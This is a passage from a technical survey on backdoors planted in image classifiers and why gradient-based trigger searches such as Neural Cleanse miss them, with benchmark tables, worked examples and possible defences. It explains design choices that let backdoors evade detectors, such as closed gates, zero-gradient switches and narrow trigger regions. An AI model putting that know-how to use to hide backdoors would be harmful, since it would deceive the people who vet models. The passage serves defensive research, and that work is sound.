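The comparison is seriously flawed because the BadNets and Trojan Attack networks each had one infected class, whereas TrojanNet had a separate trigger for each of its 43 classes. The anomaly index fails even when only half the classes have backdoors, as in the earlier ten-class example, so there was no reason to expect it to work here, however clearly each backdoor shows up in the gradients.

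Ordinary backdoors can avoid a high index in the same way. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) put four kinds of trained backdoor, none with a deliberately closed gate, into all 43 traffic-sign classes, and Neural Cleanse's highest index was between 1.22 and 1.80. When three of the four kinds infected only one class and worked on images of any other class, Neural Cleanse flagged the right class each time.

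The low index is therefore weak evidence about TrojanNet's gradient, and the triggers that the search recovered are better evidence. When Wang and colleagues infected all 43 traffic-sign classes with ordinary backdoors, the recovered triggers were still accurate enough that retraining the network with them cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%. For TrojanNet, the recovered trigger for an infected class was as large as one for a clean class, which infecting every class does not explain. However, Tang and colleagues show this result only in example pictures, without mask sizes.

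Neural Cleanse changes the images as it searches, so the module also has to stay inactive on the patterns tried along the way. A 4×4 patch of black and white pixels can have 65,536 patterns, and only one is the trigger for a given class. Tang and colleagues trained the module to stay inactive on other black-and-white patterns and on pieces of ordinary photographs. The gradient may therefore be no more useful for improving a candidate with most of the 16 pixels right than for improving one with most of them wrong.

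### The TrojanZoo comparison

Pang and colleagues included TrojanNet in their TrojanZoo benchmark as ESB ("Embarrassingly-Simple-Backdoor"). They made ten backdoored models for each of eight attacks in every setting and averaged the results. The table gives the anomaly index of the target class. DeepInspect is similar to Neural Cleanse but uses a second network to generate candidate triggers.

| Detector | BadNets | TrojanNet | Other six attacks |
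|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 3.08 | 0.04 | 1.66 to 2.69 |
| TABOR | 3.26 | 0.89 | 1.89 to 2.49 |
| NeuronInspect | 1.28 | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.11 |
| DeepInspect | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.21 to 0.76 |

An index of 0.04 means that the target class's mask was almost exactly the median size. Neural Cleanse and TABOR each gave average indices above 2 for six of the other seven attacks, so the contrast with TrojanNet is real. The NeuronInspect and DeepInspect rows are much less informative because neither detector's index reached 2 for any attack. NeuronInspect's index for TrojanNet, 0.71, was higher than its index for three of the ordinary backdoors.

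NeuronInspect's weak results may come from its settings. The detector combines three measures, one of which is how much heat maps differ between images. In the original traffic-sign tests, Huang and colleagues gave that measure ten times the weight of each of the other two. In TrojanZoo, it had 100,000 times their weight, so the detector may in effect have relied on it alone. With the published weights, NeuronInspect detected the ordinary backdoors in the original TrojanNet test, but all 43 classes were infected in that test. Neither test clearly shows how NeuronInspect would perform on a single closed gate.

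TrojanZoo's implementation of the module also appears to give every class its own trigger. If so, the index of 0.04 has the same weakness as the original test. Pang and colleagues also compared the recovered triggers with the real 9-pixel ones, and this comparison does not depend on finding an outlier. For BadNets, Neural Cleanse recovered a mask with a size of 4.98 and an overlap of 0.55 (the number of positions in both masks divided by the number in either). For TrojanNet, its mask had a size of 35.16 and no overlap. TABOR's mask for TrojanNet was larger, at 43.37, and also had no overlap. Neural Cleanse's masks for the other six attacks were all smaller than 9.

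TrojanNet's real trigger was about a quarter the size of the mask that Neural Cleanse found, so the search missed a much smaller solution. This is the strongest published evidence that the search could not follow the gradient to the trigger. It does not show how much of the failure came from the module's closed gate and how much from the way the merge layer treats the host's output.

### Easy to miss and easy to break

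In the same benchmark, TrojanNet was the easiest of the eight backdoors to disable. Pang and colleagues applied five treatments that do not require knowing whether a backdoor exists. The table shows how many percentage points each treatment took off the attack success rate, and how much it reduced clean accuracy for the TrojanNet models.

| Treatment | Drop for TrojanNet | Drop for the other seven attacks | Cost in clean accuracy |
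|---|---|---|---|
| Adding faint noise and averaging the predictions | 89.1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shrinking the image slightly and enlarging it again | 89.9 | 0.2 to 67.8 | 4.0 |
| Rebuilding the image with an autoencoder | 87.8 | 4.6 to 78.6 | 11.2 |
| Removing rarely used neurons, then retraining briefly | 100 | 26.9 to 89.1 | 0.2 |
| Retraining on adversarial images | 100 | 83.2 to 90.1 | 10.9 |

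The noise result is the most striking, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 1% of the brightness range and barely affected the other seven backdoors. Shrinking the image to 95% of its size was a similarly mild change. With ten classes, about a tenth of images would be assigned to the target class anyway, so a drop of almost 90 points probably means that the trigger had stopped working altogether.

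Pang and colleagues attribute this to the hard-coded trigger and modified architecture, because a slight change to either the input or the model can destroy the backdoor. Their results for transparent triggers fit this explanation. With an 80% transparent trigger, BadNets still succeeded on 72.4% of CIFAR-10 images, but TrojanNet succeeded on only 10.3%.

The fragility and the failed trigger search probably have a common cause. TrojanNet's gate opens only for patterns very close to the exact trigger. From almost every starting point, the gate is shut and a search has no gradient to follow, while a small change to a triggered image shuts the gate again. A gate can stay shut on clean images without being this fragile. A gate that opened gradually as the corner of an image got brighter would tolerate noise well, and a search that brightened the corner would also be more likely to open it.

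The results for retraining are harder to explain. The gradient that would change the module's weights has to pass through the same nearly flat output neuron as the gradient that would reach the pixels, so retraining on images without the trigger should barely change the module. Batch normalisation in TrojanZoo's version of the module may explain the results. It rescales each neuron's values using running averages, which retraining normally updates from whatever images pass through the network, even without a gradient. This could have disrupted a module that responds only to exact patterns, but Pang and colleagues did not test the cause.

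Adding noise and removing neurons barely reduce accuracy, so a cautious user could apply them to any model. But neither treatment reveals that a backdoor was there, and adding noise had no effect on the other attacks.

Some detectors that examine incoming images can also exploit the module's precision. NEO, for example, covers parts of an image and checks whether the prediction changes. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it caught 64% of the images with a TrojanNet trigger, compared with 23% to 36% for the other attacks. STRIP blends each incoming image with a clean one, on the assumption that a trigger will still control the prediction. It caught only 10% of TrojanNet's triggers, perhaps because blending destroys them.

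Comparing the model with its specification is a much simpler check. Pang and colleagues point out that this exposes attacks that change the architecture. A network sold as VGG16 should not have a second branch that runs from 16 pixels to an extra layer at the end, and finding that branch takes no images, gradients or statistics. If the developer supplies a custom design, the buyer needs a trustworthy description of what the network should contain, but even then a separate branch that reads one small patch would be odd in an image classifier.

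### Size and the closed gate

The number of neurons does not appear in the gradient of the gated model, so a much larger module behind the same gate would be just as hard to detect. Gradient detectors could easily find the same 32 neurons if the gate were leaky and the slope steep. The gradient inside the module is also usable. When Tang and colleagues searched for an input that strongly activates one of the module's neurons, the input they found revealed the trigger's position.

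Small size also helps the attacker because the extra parameters add almost nothing to the size of the model file. The module reads only 16 pixels, so on a 32×32 image it contributes nothing to the gradient at the other 1,008 positions. The same would be true of a very large module connected to those 16 pixels.

TrojanNet's separation from the host probably matters more than its size. The module shares no neurons with the host, so its designers could train it to output almost nothing when no trigger is present, without affecting the ordinary task. The separation also makes the module visible to anyone who inspects the architecture.

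A sound derivation and experiments support the closed-gate explanation, but the experiments changed several things at once. A direct test would infect a single class, keep the 32 neurons and the merge layer fixed, and vary only how far the gate is closed on clean images. If the closed gate is the cause, the recovered mask should shrink towards the real trigger as the gate becomes leakier. Repeating the test with a much larger module behind the same gate would show whether size has an independent effect.

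## Narrow paths inside an existing network: when the gradient is exactly zero

TrojanNet adds an extra branch that anyone can see by comparing the model with its specification. Two later attacks instead overwrite a few of the host network's own neurons, so the layers, number of neurons and file size stay the same. Both attacks create a narrow path from the pixels to the target class's score, and Neural Cleanse missed both. One set of researchers thinks the path's gradient is too small to notice next to the host's. The other proves that the gradient is exactly zero, under a condition that a search can sometimes break.

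### Subnet replacement

*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) replaces a path that is usually one channel wide. A channel is the output of one convolutional filter, and VGG-16 has between 64 and 512 of them in each convolutional layer. The path uses less than 0.05% of VGG-16's capacity. It has no connections to neighbouring channels and joins the rest of the network only at the end, where it adds its output to the target class's score. That output should be about 0 on clean images and large, for example 20, on images with the trigger.

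The path does not depend on the host's weights, so the same path works in any network with the same architecture. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues put the path into ten separately trained networks of each architecture. For ImageNet, they used one pretrained network of each architecture and replaced ten randomly chosen paths, one at a time.

| Dataset | Host network | Median attack success | Median loss of clean accuracy (points) | Smallest and largest loss |
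|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 | 0.05 to 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 | 1.36 to 65.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 | 5.85 to 19.30 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.92% | 1.28 | 0.58 to 4.06 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100% | 5.68 | 2.27 to 18.35 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 | 7.78 to 32.91 |

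The backdoor works almost perfectly everywhere, but the loss of clean accuracy varies widely. Qi and colleagues attribute this loss to the host losing a channel it was using and to the path sometimes responding to clean images. Losing a channel matters more in narrow networks. One channel is 0.2% of each of VGG-16's widest layers, but about 6% of each of ResNet-110's narrowest layers, which have 16 channels. In one ResNet-110, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 27.9%, low enough that any user would have rejected the network.

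A wide host therefore helps the attacker pass the accuracy test, which is separate from hiding the gradient. For compact networks, a defender who knows the original model's accuracy has a useful check. On ImageNet, every replacement in MobileNet-V2 lowered accuracy by at least 7.8 points.

Narrow paths are also limited in what they can recognise. When the trigger was a photo filter applied to the whole image, even a path three channels wide could not reliably separate filtered images from clean ones. With an attack success rate of 92%, VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.4% to 63.0%. Settings that kept accuracy at 70.2% gave an attack success rate of only 18%.

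### How three defences fared against the replaced path

Qi and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on two VGG-16 networks with the same trigger, one backdoored with poisoned data and the other by subnet replacement. For the poisoned network, the recovered masks had sizes below 5 and matched the real trigger. For the subnet-replacement network, the sizes were above 40, and the recovered patterns looked like a bird, the target class. These patterns worked about equally well on the clean network before the replacement, so the search had found features the host network already had. The test covers only one network of each kind, and Qi and colleagues do not report an anomaly index.

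They explain the result using the sum of gradients described earlier. They argue that the path contributes much less to this sum than the host does, because the path is so small and the rest of the network is active as usual. They do not report measurements of either contribution.

Training is a better explanation than small size for why a search misses the path. It keeps the path's output near 0 on all clean images, so most of the rise happens on inputs that already resemble the trigger. A path that outputs 0 on a clean image and 20 on the same image with the trigger has to rise by 20 somewhere in between, however few channels it has. If the output rose evenly as the trigger faded in, each tenth of the way would add 2 points to the target score, and a search could probably follow that.

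The Fine-Pruning defence removes neurons from the last convolutional layer that are rarely active on clean images, then retrains the network. With 95% of the layer's channels removed, it cut the poisoned backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, while the replaced path's success rate went from 97.75% to 99.03%. Both networks lost about 20 points of clean accuracy. Qi and colleagues point out that only the path's last hidden neuron has to be inactive on clean images. The path's channels in the convolutional layers can be active on those images, so Fine-Pruning won't necessarily remove them.

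STRIP, which blends incoming images with clean ones, did better. With a false alarm rate of 10%, it caught 89.25% of triggered images for the replaced path and 81.70% for the poisoned network. It caught far fewer of TrojanNet's triggers in the TrojanZoo benchmark, so this path probably responds to altered triggers much more reliably than TrojanNet does. Qi and colleagues also trained a path two channels wide to recognise the trigger at different sizes and angles, and it responded in 75% of 28 photographs of real scenes. A path that responds to more variations of its trigger gives a trigger search more patterns to find, but they did not run Neural Cleanse on the two-channel path.

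### A switch in the first layer

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes DFBA, an even narrower path with one neuron per layer, or one filter in a convolutional layer. The first-layer neuron is a switch that takes input only from the trigger pixels. The later neurons amplify its output and pass it on, so when the switch outputs 0, the whole path outputs 0.

The switch is a ReLU. Write w(n) for its weight on pixel n, x(n) for the pixel's value in the image and δ(n) for its value in the trigger. Every trigger pixel is at whichever end of its range raises the switch's input most. The output is then

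ReLU(λ − Σ |w(n) · (x(n) − δ(n))|),

where the sum runs over the trigger pixels. The sum measures how far the image is from the trigger, and λ is the largest distance that the switch tolerates. At that distance or beyond, the switch is closed and its output is exactly 0.

Cao and colleagues tested ten combinations of dataset and network, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. The switch opened only once in 185,260 checks on clean test images, and it opened for every triggered image. The attack success rate was 100% in all ten cases, and clean accuracy fell by between 0.02 and 2.68 points. The largest losses were on ImageNet, at 2.62 points for ResNet-50 and 2.68 for ResNet-101. False responses to clean images were too rare to explain the drop in accuracy, so it must come from the neurons that the host lost.

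### A worked example

This example uses the ReLU from earlier sections that adds up four corner pixels, but here it switches on only when the sum exceeds 3.9. In DFBA's terms, the weights are 1, the trigger is four white pixels and λ is 0.1. The rest of the path multiplies the ReLU's output by 1,000 and adds it to the target score, and the host contributes a gradient of 0.8 at each corner pixel. The table shows what happens as all four pixels brighten together.

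| Brightness of each pixel | Sum | Switch output | Added to target score | Path's gradient per pixel | Total gradient per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.97 | 3.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.98 | 3.92 | 0.02 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000.8 |

When the pixels are at a brightness of 0.97, they are almost right, but the gradient is the same as when they are black. The switch would also stay closed if three pixels were white and one was at 0.85. Once it opens, the path's gradient is more than a thousand times the host's, so a search would be very unlikely to miss the path.

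Neural Cleanse starts with clean images, where these corners are black. With a white pattern, the mask has to average more than 0.975 over the four pixels before the path has any effect. Until then, the closed ReLU has zero slope, so only the host's gradient and the size penalty act on the mask. TrojanNet's sigmoid gate, by contrast, has a tiny slope even when closed.

### What the theorem proves

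Cao and colleagues compare the backdoored network with a pruned copy that lacks the path's neurons. Proposition 2, their main result on gradient-based detectors, covers detectors that use only the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. If the input does not open the switch, such a detector gives the same result for both networks, because a closed switch contributes nothing to the gradient.

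Neural Cleanse also uses the network's outputs, because it computes a loss. Proposition 1 covers detectors that use only the outputs on a fixed dataset, again provided nothing in the dataset opens the switch. The same argument covers detectors that use both outputs and gradients, because the networks have identical outputs and gradients when the switch is closed.

"Undetectable" here means that the path gives the detector no evidence beyond what it would get from the pruned network. If Neural Cleanse raises a false alarm on the pruned network, it raises the same alarm on the backdoored one.

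The condition on the inputs matters more. NeuronInspect computes gradients only on clean images, so the number of clean images that open the switch is almost enough to determine whether the gradient is exactly zero. But Neural Cleanse computes gradients on images it has modified, which that number doesn't cover.

If we run Neural Cleanse on both networks with the same starting mask and the same images in the same order, the first gradient is identical, and so is the first step. If the new candidate leaves the switch closed, the next step is identical too, so the two runs can differ only after some candidate opens the switch. Neural Cleanse therefore finds the trigger only if the same search on the pruned network would have reached the trigger's neighbourhood by chance.

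Cao and colleagues argue that the path is very hard to activate without the trigger, and their experiments support this, but they do not prove that it never happens. Their result is much narrower than a proof that no efficient detector could succeed.

### The six defences

Cao and colleagues tested two detectors and four methods for removing backdoors. The percentages in the table are attack success rates after the defence unless otherwise noted.

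| Defence | How it works | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small trigger | Detected 0 of 5 | Detected 0 of 5 |
| MNTD | A second network judges the model by its outputs on selected inputs | Detected 0 of 5 for each of two architectures | Detected 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning | Retrains on clean images | Remained high | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons with low activations on clean images, then retrains | Remained high (modified path) | 100% |
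| I-BAU | Alternates between finding a harmful perturbation and retraining against it | 100% for both architectures | 10%, but clean accuracy fell from 80.15% to 18.59% |
| Lipschitz pruning | Removes neurons whose output can change unusually fast | Remained high (modified path) | 100% |

I-BAU's result on CIFAR-10 is not a real success, because random guessing would also give 10%, and this network did little better than chance on clean images.

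Fine-tuning on clean images fails for the same reason as the trigger search. While the switch is closed, the gradient with respect to the path's own weights is also zero, so fine-tuning leaves them unchanged. Cao and colleagues prove this in Proposition 3.

Pruning is a more serious threat to the original design. If DFBA's switch neuron outputs 0 on every clean image, a defender can remove it without changing the network's output on any of those images. This would not show that the neuron was malicious, since networks without a backdoor can have inactive neurons too.

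Cao and colleagues therefore used modified versions of the path against the two pruning defences. In the version for Fine-Pruning, clean images also activate the path, so the theorem's condition no longer holds. Neural Cleanse still detected none of five such networks. Another variant was tested in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its switch was more active on clean images than many ordinary filters were. This variant had an anomaly index of 1.138, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it loses the theoretical guarantee.

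These two results are hard to explain, because an open switch passes a gradient, and with so much amplification that gradient should be large. Cao and colleagues do not report the gradients or the recovered masks for either version. The search may have failed for some other reason, but not because the path was exactly silent on all clean images.

A seventh defence, PatchCleanser, covers different parts of each incoming image and compares the predictions. On ImageNet, it reduced the success of small DFBA triggers to chance, but it did not help against triggers of 31×31 pixels (1.9% of the image) or more, which were larger than the patch it used as a cover.

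### Handcrafted backdoors without an exact switch

Changing weights directly does not by itself defeat Neural Cleanse. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also edit the weights of a trained network, but they typically use between 3% and 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer. On handwritten digits, whether their backdoors evaded Neural Cleanse depended on the size of the trigger and how often it worked:

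- With a checkerboard larger than 12×12 pixels, the detection rate fell to 10% or less, while the trigger still worked more than 98% of the time.
- With an 8×8 checkerboard, the detection rate reached zero only after they had lowered the success rate to 93%.
- With a 4×4 checkerboard, evasion meant reducing the success rate by 46%.

A 12×12 square covers 18% of the image, the size at which Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse stopped working on ordinary poisoned digit networks. The search also requires a pattern that works on at least 99% of images, so if the trigger works on only 93%, the search has to make the mask larger. Neither explanation requires the gradient to be zero.

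DFBA evaded Neural Cleanse with a 4×4 trigger that always worked. Cao and colleagues, citing results from Hong and colleagues, report that Neural Cleanse detects 100% of the handcrafted backdoors in the same setting. The closed switch is the most likely reason for the difference, although the two attacks also differ in how many neurons they use and how they choose the trigger.

Hong and colleagues did find that handcrafted backdoors were harder to recover than poisoned ones with another gradient method. They searched for perturbations that changed the network's prediction, then cut out the 4×4 patch where the trigger would be. In fully connected networks, patches from poisoned models worked on 44% to 97% of images, compared with 13% to 19% for handcrafted ones. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the patches hardly worked for either kind of backdoor.

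### Ways a search might open the switch

The theorem holds only while the switch stays closed. A defender could try to open it with random restarts, larger steps, smoother activation functions or starting points other than clean images. Cao and colleagues discuss smoother activations but do not test them, and do not examine the other three.

**Random restarts.** If a restart leaves the switch closed, the gradient is zero again, as in the first run. Cao and colleagues calculate that, for a 4×4 grey trigger with λ = 1 and weights of at least 1, random pixel values have at most about a 3 in a billion chance of opening the switch. Their calculation includes pixel values outside the valid range. Without those, the chance is at most 1 in 16!, or about 5 in 100 trillion.

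Restarting from patches of only black and white pixels is much more promising, because DFBA's trigger pixels are always at their minimum or maximum value. There are 65,536 such 4×4 patches in greyscale images, and a defender could try them all on a small network without computing any gradients. Cao and colleagues report that a 2×2 trigger also works every time on handwritten digits, and there are only 16 such patches of that size. A 4×4 patch in a colour image has 48 values, which gives about 280 trillion combinations, too many to try them all.

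**Large steps.** A large step can jump from a closed position to an open one, but the host's gradient sets the direction. The trigger's extreme pixel values help slightly. If a step overshoots the valid range and the search clips the pixel to the nearest allowed value, the pixel becomes fully black or fully white. The search then tests the black-and-white patches that the host's gradient leads to, and one of them might be the trigger.

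**Smoother activations.** Cao and colleagues consider replacing ReLU with GELU, a similar function that curves smoothly around zero. They argue that the backdoor would still work and that the change might reduce the network's accuracy. They do not discuss whether GELU would give a search for the backdoor a gradient to follow.

Using GELU for the switch would make the gradient nonzero, but possibly in the wrong direction, because GELU's slope is negative for inputs below about −0.75. In the worked example, black corner pixels put the switch's input at −3.9, where the slope is about −0.0007. After amplification by 1,000, the path adds −0.73 to each pixel's gradient, which nearly cancels the host's 0.8 and makes the corner look unimportant.

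Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a better choice because its slope is always positive. At z = −3.9 the slope is about 0.02, so the path adds nearly 20 per pixel to the gradient, in the direction of the trigger. A defender could use softplus only for the backward pass, which would leave the network's predictions unchanged. In a real network, though, the later neurons on the path would weaken this signal and every inactive neuron in the host would also pass some gradient, so it would take an experiment to show whether the path would stand out.

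**Other starting points.** The most direct option uses the first layer's weights. DFBA's trigger is defined as the pattern that maximises the switch's output. A defender can compute this pattern for any first-layer filter by making each pixel bright where the weight is positive and dark where it is negative. The ResNet-18 that Cao and colleagues used has 64 first-layer filters, which give 64 candidate patches. The defender adds each patch to some clean images and checks whether the network assigns nearly all of those images to one class.

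For the original design, one of the 64 patches should set off the backdoor. Such a patch would be very suspicious, because tiny patches normally have little control over a network. When Cao and colleagues optimised a 2×2 perturbation by gradient for comparison, it succeeded on only 9.84% of images. This check would be much less reliable if the switch were deeper in the network, because no simple formula gives the input that maximises a deeper neuron.

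A defender can also change the neurons instead of the images. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) looks for small changes to neurons' weights and biases that increase the network's errors on clean images. In ResNet-18 networks with two kinds of trained backdoor, such changes produced the backdoor's behaviour without any trigger.

Raising a closed switch's bias far enough opens it on every image, but this method uses gradients to choose its changes, and Proposition 3 shows that the gradient with respect to the path's weights and biases is also zero while the switch is closed. The method would need to start from a perturbation that already opens the switch. Forcing each neuron to a high value in turn avoids this problem, because it does not use a gradient to choose the neuron.

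## When the search path leads to the trigger and when it does not

A switch that is off passes no gradient, but a trigger search can also fail when the gradient is not zero. The search follows only the slope at its current mask and pattern, which may lead it to a pattern other than the trigger. Whether it reaches the trigger depends on how the network's output changes across the input space, so the trigger for a backdoor spread over the whole network can be as hard to find as the trigger for one in a few neurons.

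### Reading an optimisation trace

An optimisation trace records, for each step of a search, the candidate trigger, the size of its mask, the loss, and the share of images that the network assigns to the target class when the trigger is applied.

In a successful Neural Cleanse search, the loss falls and the success rate rises early. The size penalty then shrinks the mask while the success rate stays high, until the mask levels off at a size well below that of the masks for other classes. This can happen quickly, as it did in Wang and colleagues' YouTube Face network. *InverTune* (2025), a defence for CLIP models, reconstructs triggers with a search that typically converges within a few hundred iterations.

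When a search stalls, the loss either hardly moves or jumps up and down without improving. The final mask size is then weak evidence about the class. The identical mask sizes for all ten classes in *Quantization Blindspots* probably result from stalled searches.

A search that settles on an ordinary adversarial pattern is harder to recognise, because its loss curve can look like that of a successful search. The candidate pattern works and its mask shrinks, but only to about the same size as the masks for other classes. The pattern may also resemble the target class, as it did in the deep networks that Qiu and colleagues tested. A defender who has a clean network for the same task can test the pattern on it. The pattern should fail there if it depends on the planted backdoor, but will often still work if it exploits ordinary features.

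### How much a trigger can change and still work

*Gradient Shaping* offers an explanation of why searches find ordinary backdoors so easily. For an image with the trigger, the trigger effective radius is the size of the smallest change to the pixels covered by the trigger that alters the predicted class. The radius for the whole backdoor is the average over many images.

The radius is related to how steeply the output changes near a triggered image. The local Lipschitz constant measures this steepness. It is the largest value of

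‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ within a chosen distance of the triggered image. Suppose the target class has a probability of 1 on that image, and the probability falls by at most K per unit of distance. The prediction cannot change while the probability is above 0.5, so the radius is at least 0.5/K. A backdoor with a small radius must therefore have a steep slope nearby.

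Ordinary backdoors usually have a large radius. Their triggers are simple shapes, and a network that learns one from examples also responds to many imperfect versions of it. *BELT* (2023) calls these versions "fuzzy triggers" and likewise concludes that detectors rely on them. In the BadNets networks that *Gradient Shaping* examined, the trigger tolerated much larger changes than the features of the ordinary task did.

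The researchers measured the radius for ten kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10 and tested Neural Cleanse on ten clean and ten backdoored networks for each. Backdoors with a larger radius were easier to detect, and the radius accounted for about 60% of the variation in AUC (r² = 0.60). But this is a correlation across only ten points, and the backdoors also differ in other ways. Some have triggers that cover the whole image, which Neural Cleanse handles badly whatever the radius. Changing the radius while keeping the same trigger is a better test.

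### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that a search adjusts a single number x between 0 and 1, the brightness of a patch. The trigger is x = 0.8, where the loss is 0. The host network also has a weak pattern of its own at x = 0.2, where the loss is 0.6. At every point, the loss is the lower of two values:

L(x) = min(0.6 + 0.5 · |x − 0.2|, |x − 0.8| / w).

The number w sets the width of the valley around the trigger. One network has w = 0.4 and another has w = 0.02, and the trigger works perfectly in both. The search starts at x = 0.6 and replaces x with x − 0.02 · L′(x) at each step.

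| Step | x, wide valley | Loss, wide valley | x, narrow valley | Loss, narrow valley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.59 | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.58 | 0.790 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.780 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.600 |

The search reaches the trigger in four steps when the valley is wide. When the valley is narrow, the loss still falls at every step, but the search moves away from the trigger. The nonzero gradient it follows comes from the host network.

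The wide valley extends from 0.5 to 1, so half of all starting points lead to the trigger. The narrow one extends only from about 0.782 to 0.818, or 3.6% of the range.

The search can miss the trigger even when it starts inside the narrow valley. At x = 0.79 the slope is −50, so with a step size of 0.02 the search moves by 0.02 · 50 = 1 and jumps far past the trigger. With a step size of 0.0001, it reaches the trigger in two steps, but moving from 0.6 to 0.2, outside the valley, would take 8,000 steps instead of 40.

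### What the theory proves

The main theorem in *Gradient Shaping* covers losses of this kind, which depend on one number and consist of straight pieces. It assumes that steps inside the trigger's valley are too short to leave it. The proof treats the search as a process with two states, inside and outside the valley. Let q be the share of starting points outside the valley and p the chance that a step from outside lands inside. The probability that the search is inside the valley after n steps is then

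1 − q · (1 − p)ⁿ.

(The published formula contains the factor (4 − p)ⁿ instead, which would make the probability negative in long searches. The formula above follows from the two-state process in the proof.)

If the valley covers 20% of the range and each step has a 5% chance of landing in it, the search has a 94% probability of being inside after 50 steps. If the valley covers 1% and the chance per step is 0.25%, the probability is only 13%. In the example above, small steps never jump into the valley, so the probabilities stay at 50% and 3.6%.

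A real search follows the slope instead of jumping at random, so p is a rough simplification. A small radius can also be a much bigger obstacle in images, because they have many dimensions. For a trigger of 16 greyscale pixels, halving the radius in every direction divides the volume of the region where the trigger works by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. However, the search only has to start where the slopes lead to that region, and this larger area need not shrink at the same rate.

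For many dimensions, *Gradient Shaping* uses a known result about functions that satisfy the proximal Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Each step multiplies the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss by at most 1 − μ/L, where L limits how fast the gradient can change and μ is a constant from the condition. After 50 steps, at most about 0.5% of the gap remains if μ/L is 0.1, but up to 95% may remain if it is 0.001. The result covers only the speed of the search. It cannot explain why a search settles on the wrong pattern, because the condition rules out inferior local minima such as the host's pattern at x = 0.2.

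Narrow valleys also require a non-linear network. In a linear classifier, the input gradient is the same for every image. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) call the gradient's component along the trigger's direction the "trigger alignment". They prove that this alignment peaks at a finite training trigger strength, then fades as the training trigger gets stronger. The attack success rate for a fixed test-time trigger fades too, so such a backdoor cannot lose its gradient along the trigger's direction and still work equally well.

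### Detection before and after the region shrinks

Shrinking the region of inputs that activates a backdoor makes trigger inversion less effective. *Gradient Shaping* tests this with seven kinds of backdoor, each in an ordinary version and one with a smaller radius. The table shows the AUC of four detectors for VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10, where 50% is no better than guessing. K-Arm builds on Neural Cleanse, and Pixel is a search method without a mask.

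| Detector | BadNets | BadNets, smaller radius | Other six backdoors | Other six, smaller radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% | 65.2% to 79.2% | 52.5% to 58.8% |
| TABOR | 84.0% | 56.1% | 63.2% to 77.1% | 54.5% to 59.9% |
| K-Arm | 85.3% | 60.1% | 68.2% to 78.8% | 57.2% to 71.9% |
| Pixel | 91.8% | 80.2% | 69.6% to 87.9% | 61.4% to 76.0% |

Every detector did worse on every backdoor, and the results for handwritten digits and Tiny ImageNet are similar. The exact figures call for some caution because it is unclear which networks each one covers. The researchers describe training two networks for each backdoor, dataset and architecture, which is too few to produce an AUC such as 79.9%.

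For the backdoors with a smaller radius, the recovered masks overlapped the real ones by less than 20%, compared with about 10% to 60% for the ordinary versions. The recovered patterns also worked almost as well on clean networks as on the backdoored ones, so the searches had apparently settled on ordinary adversarial patterns, like the search that ended at x = 0.2 in the example.

These patterns were of little use for repair. In the version with a smaller radius, the real trigger still worked on 87.2% of CIFAR-10 images after the model was retrained with the trigger that Neural Cleanse had recovered. With ordinary BadNets, the real trigger worked on only 11.1% after the same kind of retraining.

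Smaller steps did not solve the problem. The AUC of Neural Cleanse stayed low with three optimisers and step sizes down to 0.0001, and was around 55% for the smallest step. One of the optimisers also used the curvature of the loss. This suggests that the search failed mainly because it did not reach the right valley, rather than because it jumped over it, although a search with very small steps may also need far more of them to make progress.

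The number of neurons does not explain these results. The backdoors came from ordinary training on poisoned data, which did not confine them to a narrow path or a separate module. The radius describes which inputs activate a backdoor, and recognising those inputs can involve a large part of the network.

A smaller radius also did not make the trigger as fragile as TrojanNet's. In a ResNet-101 with the BadNets trigger, the strongest JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 39.2% for the ordinary backdoor and 42.5% for the one with a smaller radius. But if the radius shrinks so far that the trigger tolerates less noise than ordinary images do, a defender can disable the backdoor by adding noise to every input, as Pang and colleagues did with TrojanNet.

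### Making the search smoother

Pixel, the detector that performed best, predates this attack. Tao, Shen and colleagues introduced it in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* because Neural Cleanse often gets stuck even when a much better pattern exists.

They trace the problem to multiplying the mask by the pattern. If the mask at a pixel is 0.05, the pattern's gradient there is only 5% of g, the gradient at the modified image. If the pattern matches the image, the mask's gradient is zero. Each variable can therefore shrink the other's gradient, even where g is large.

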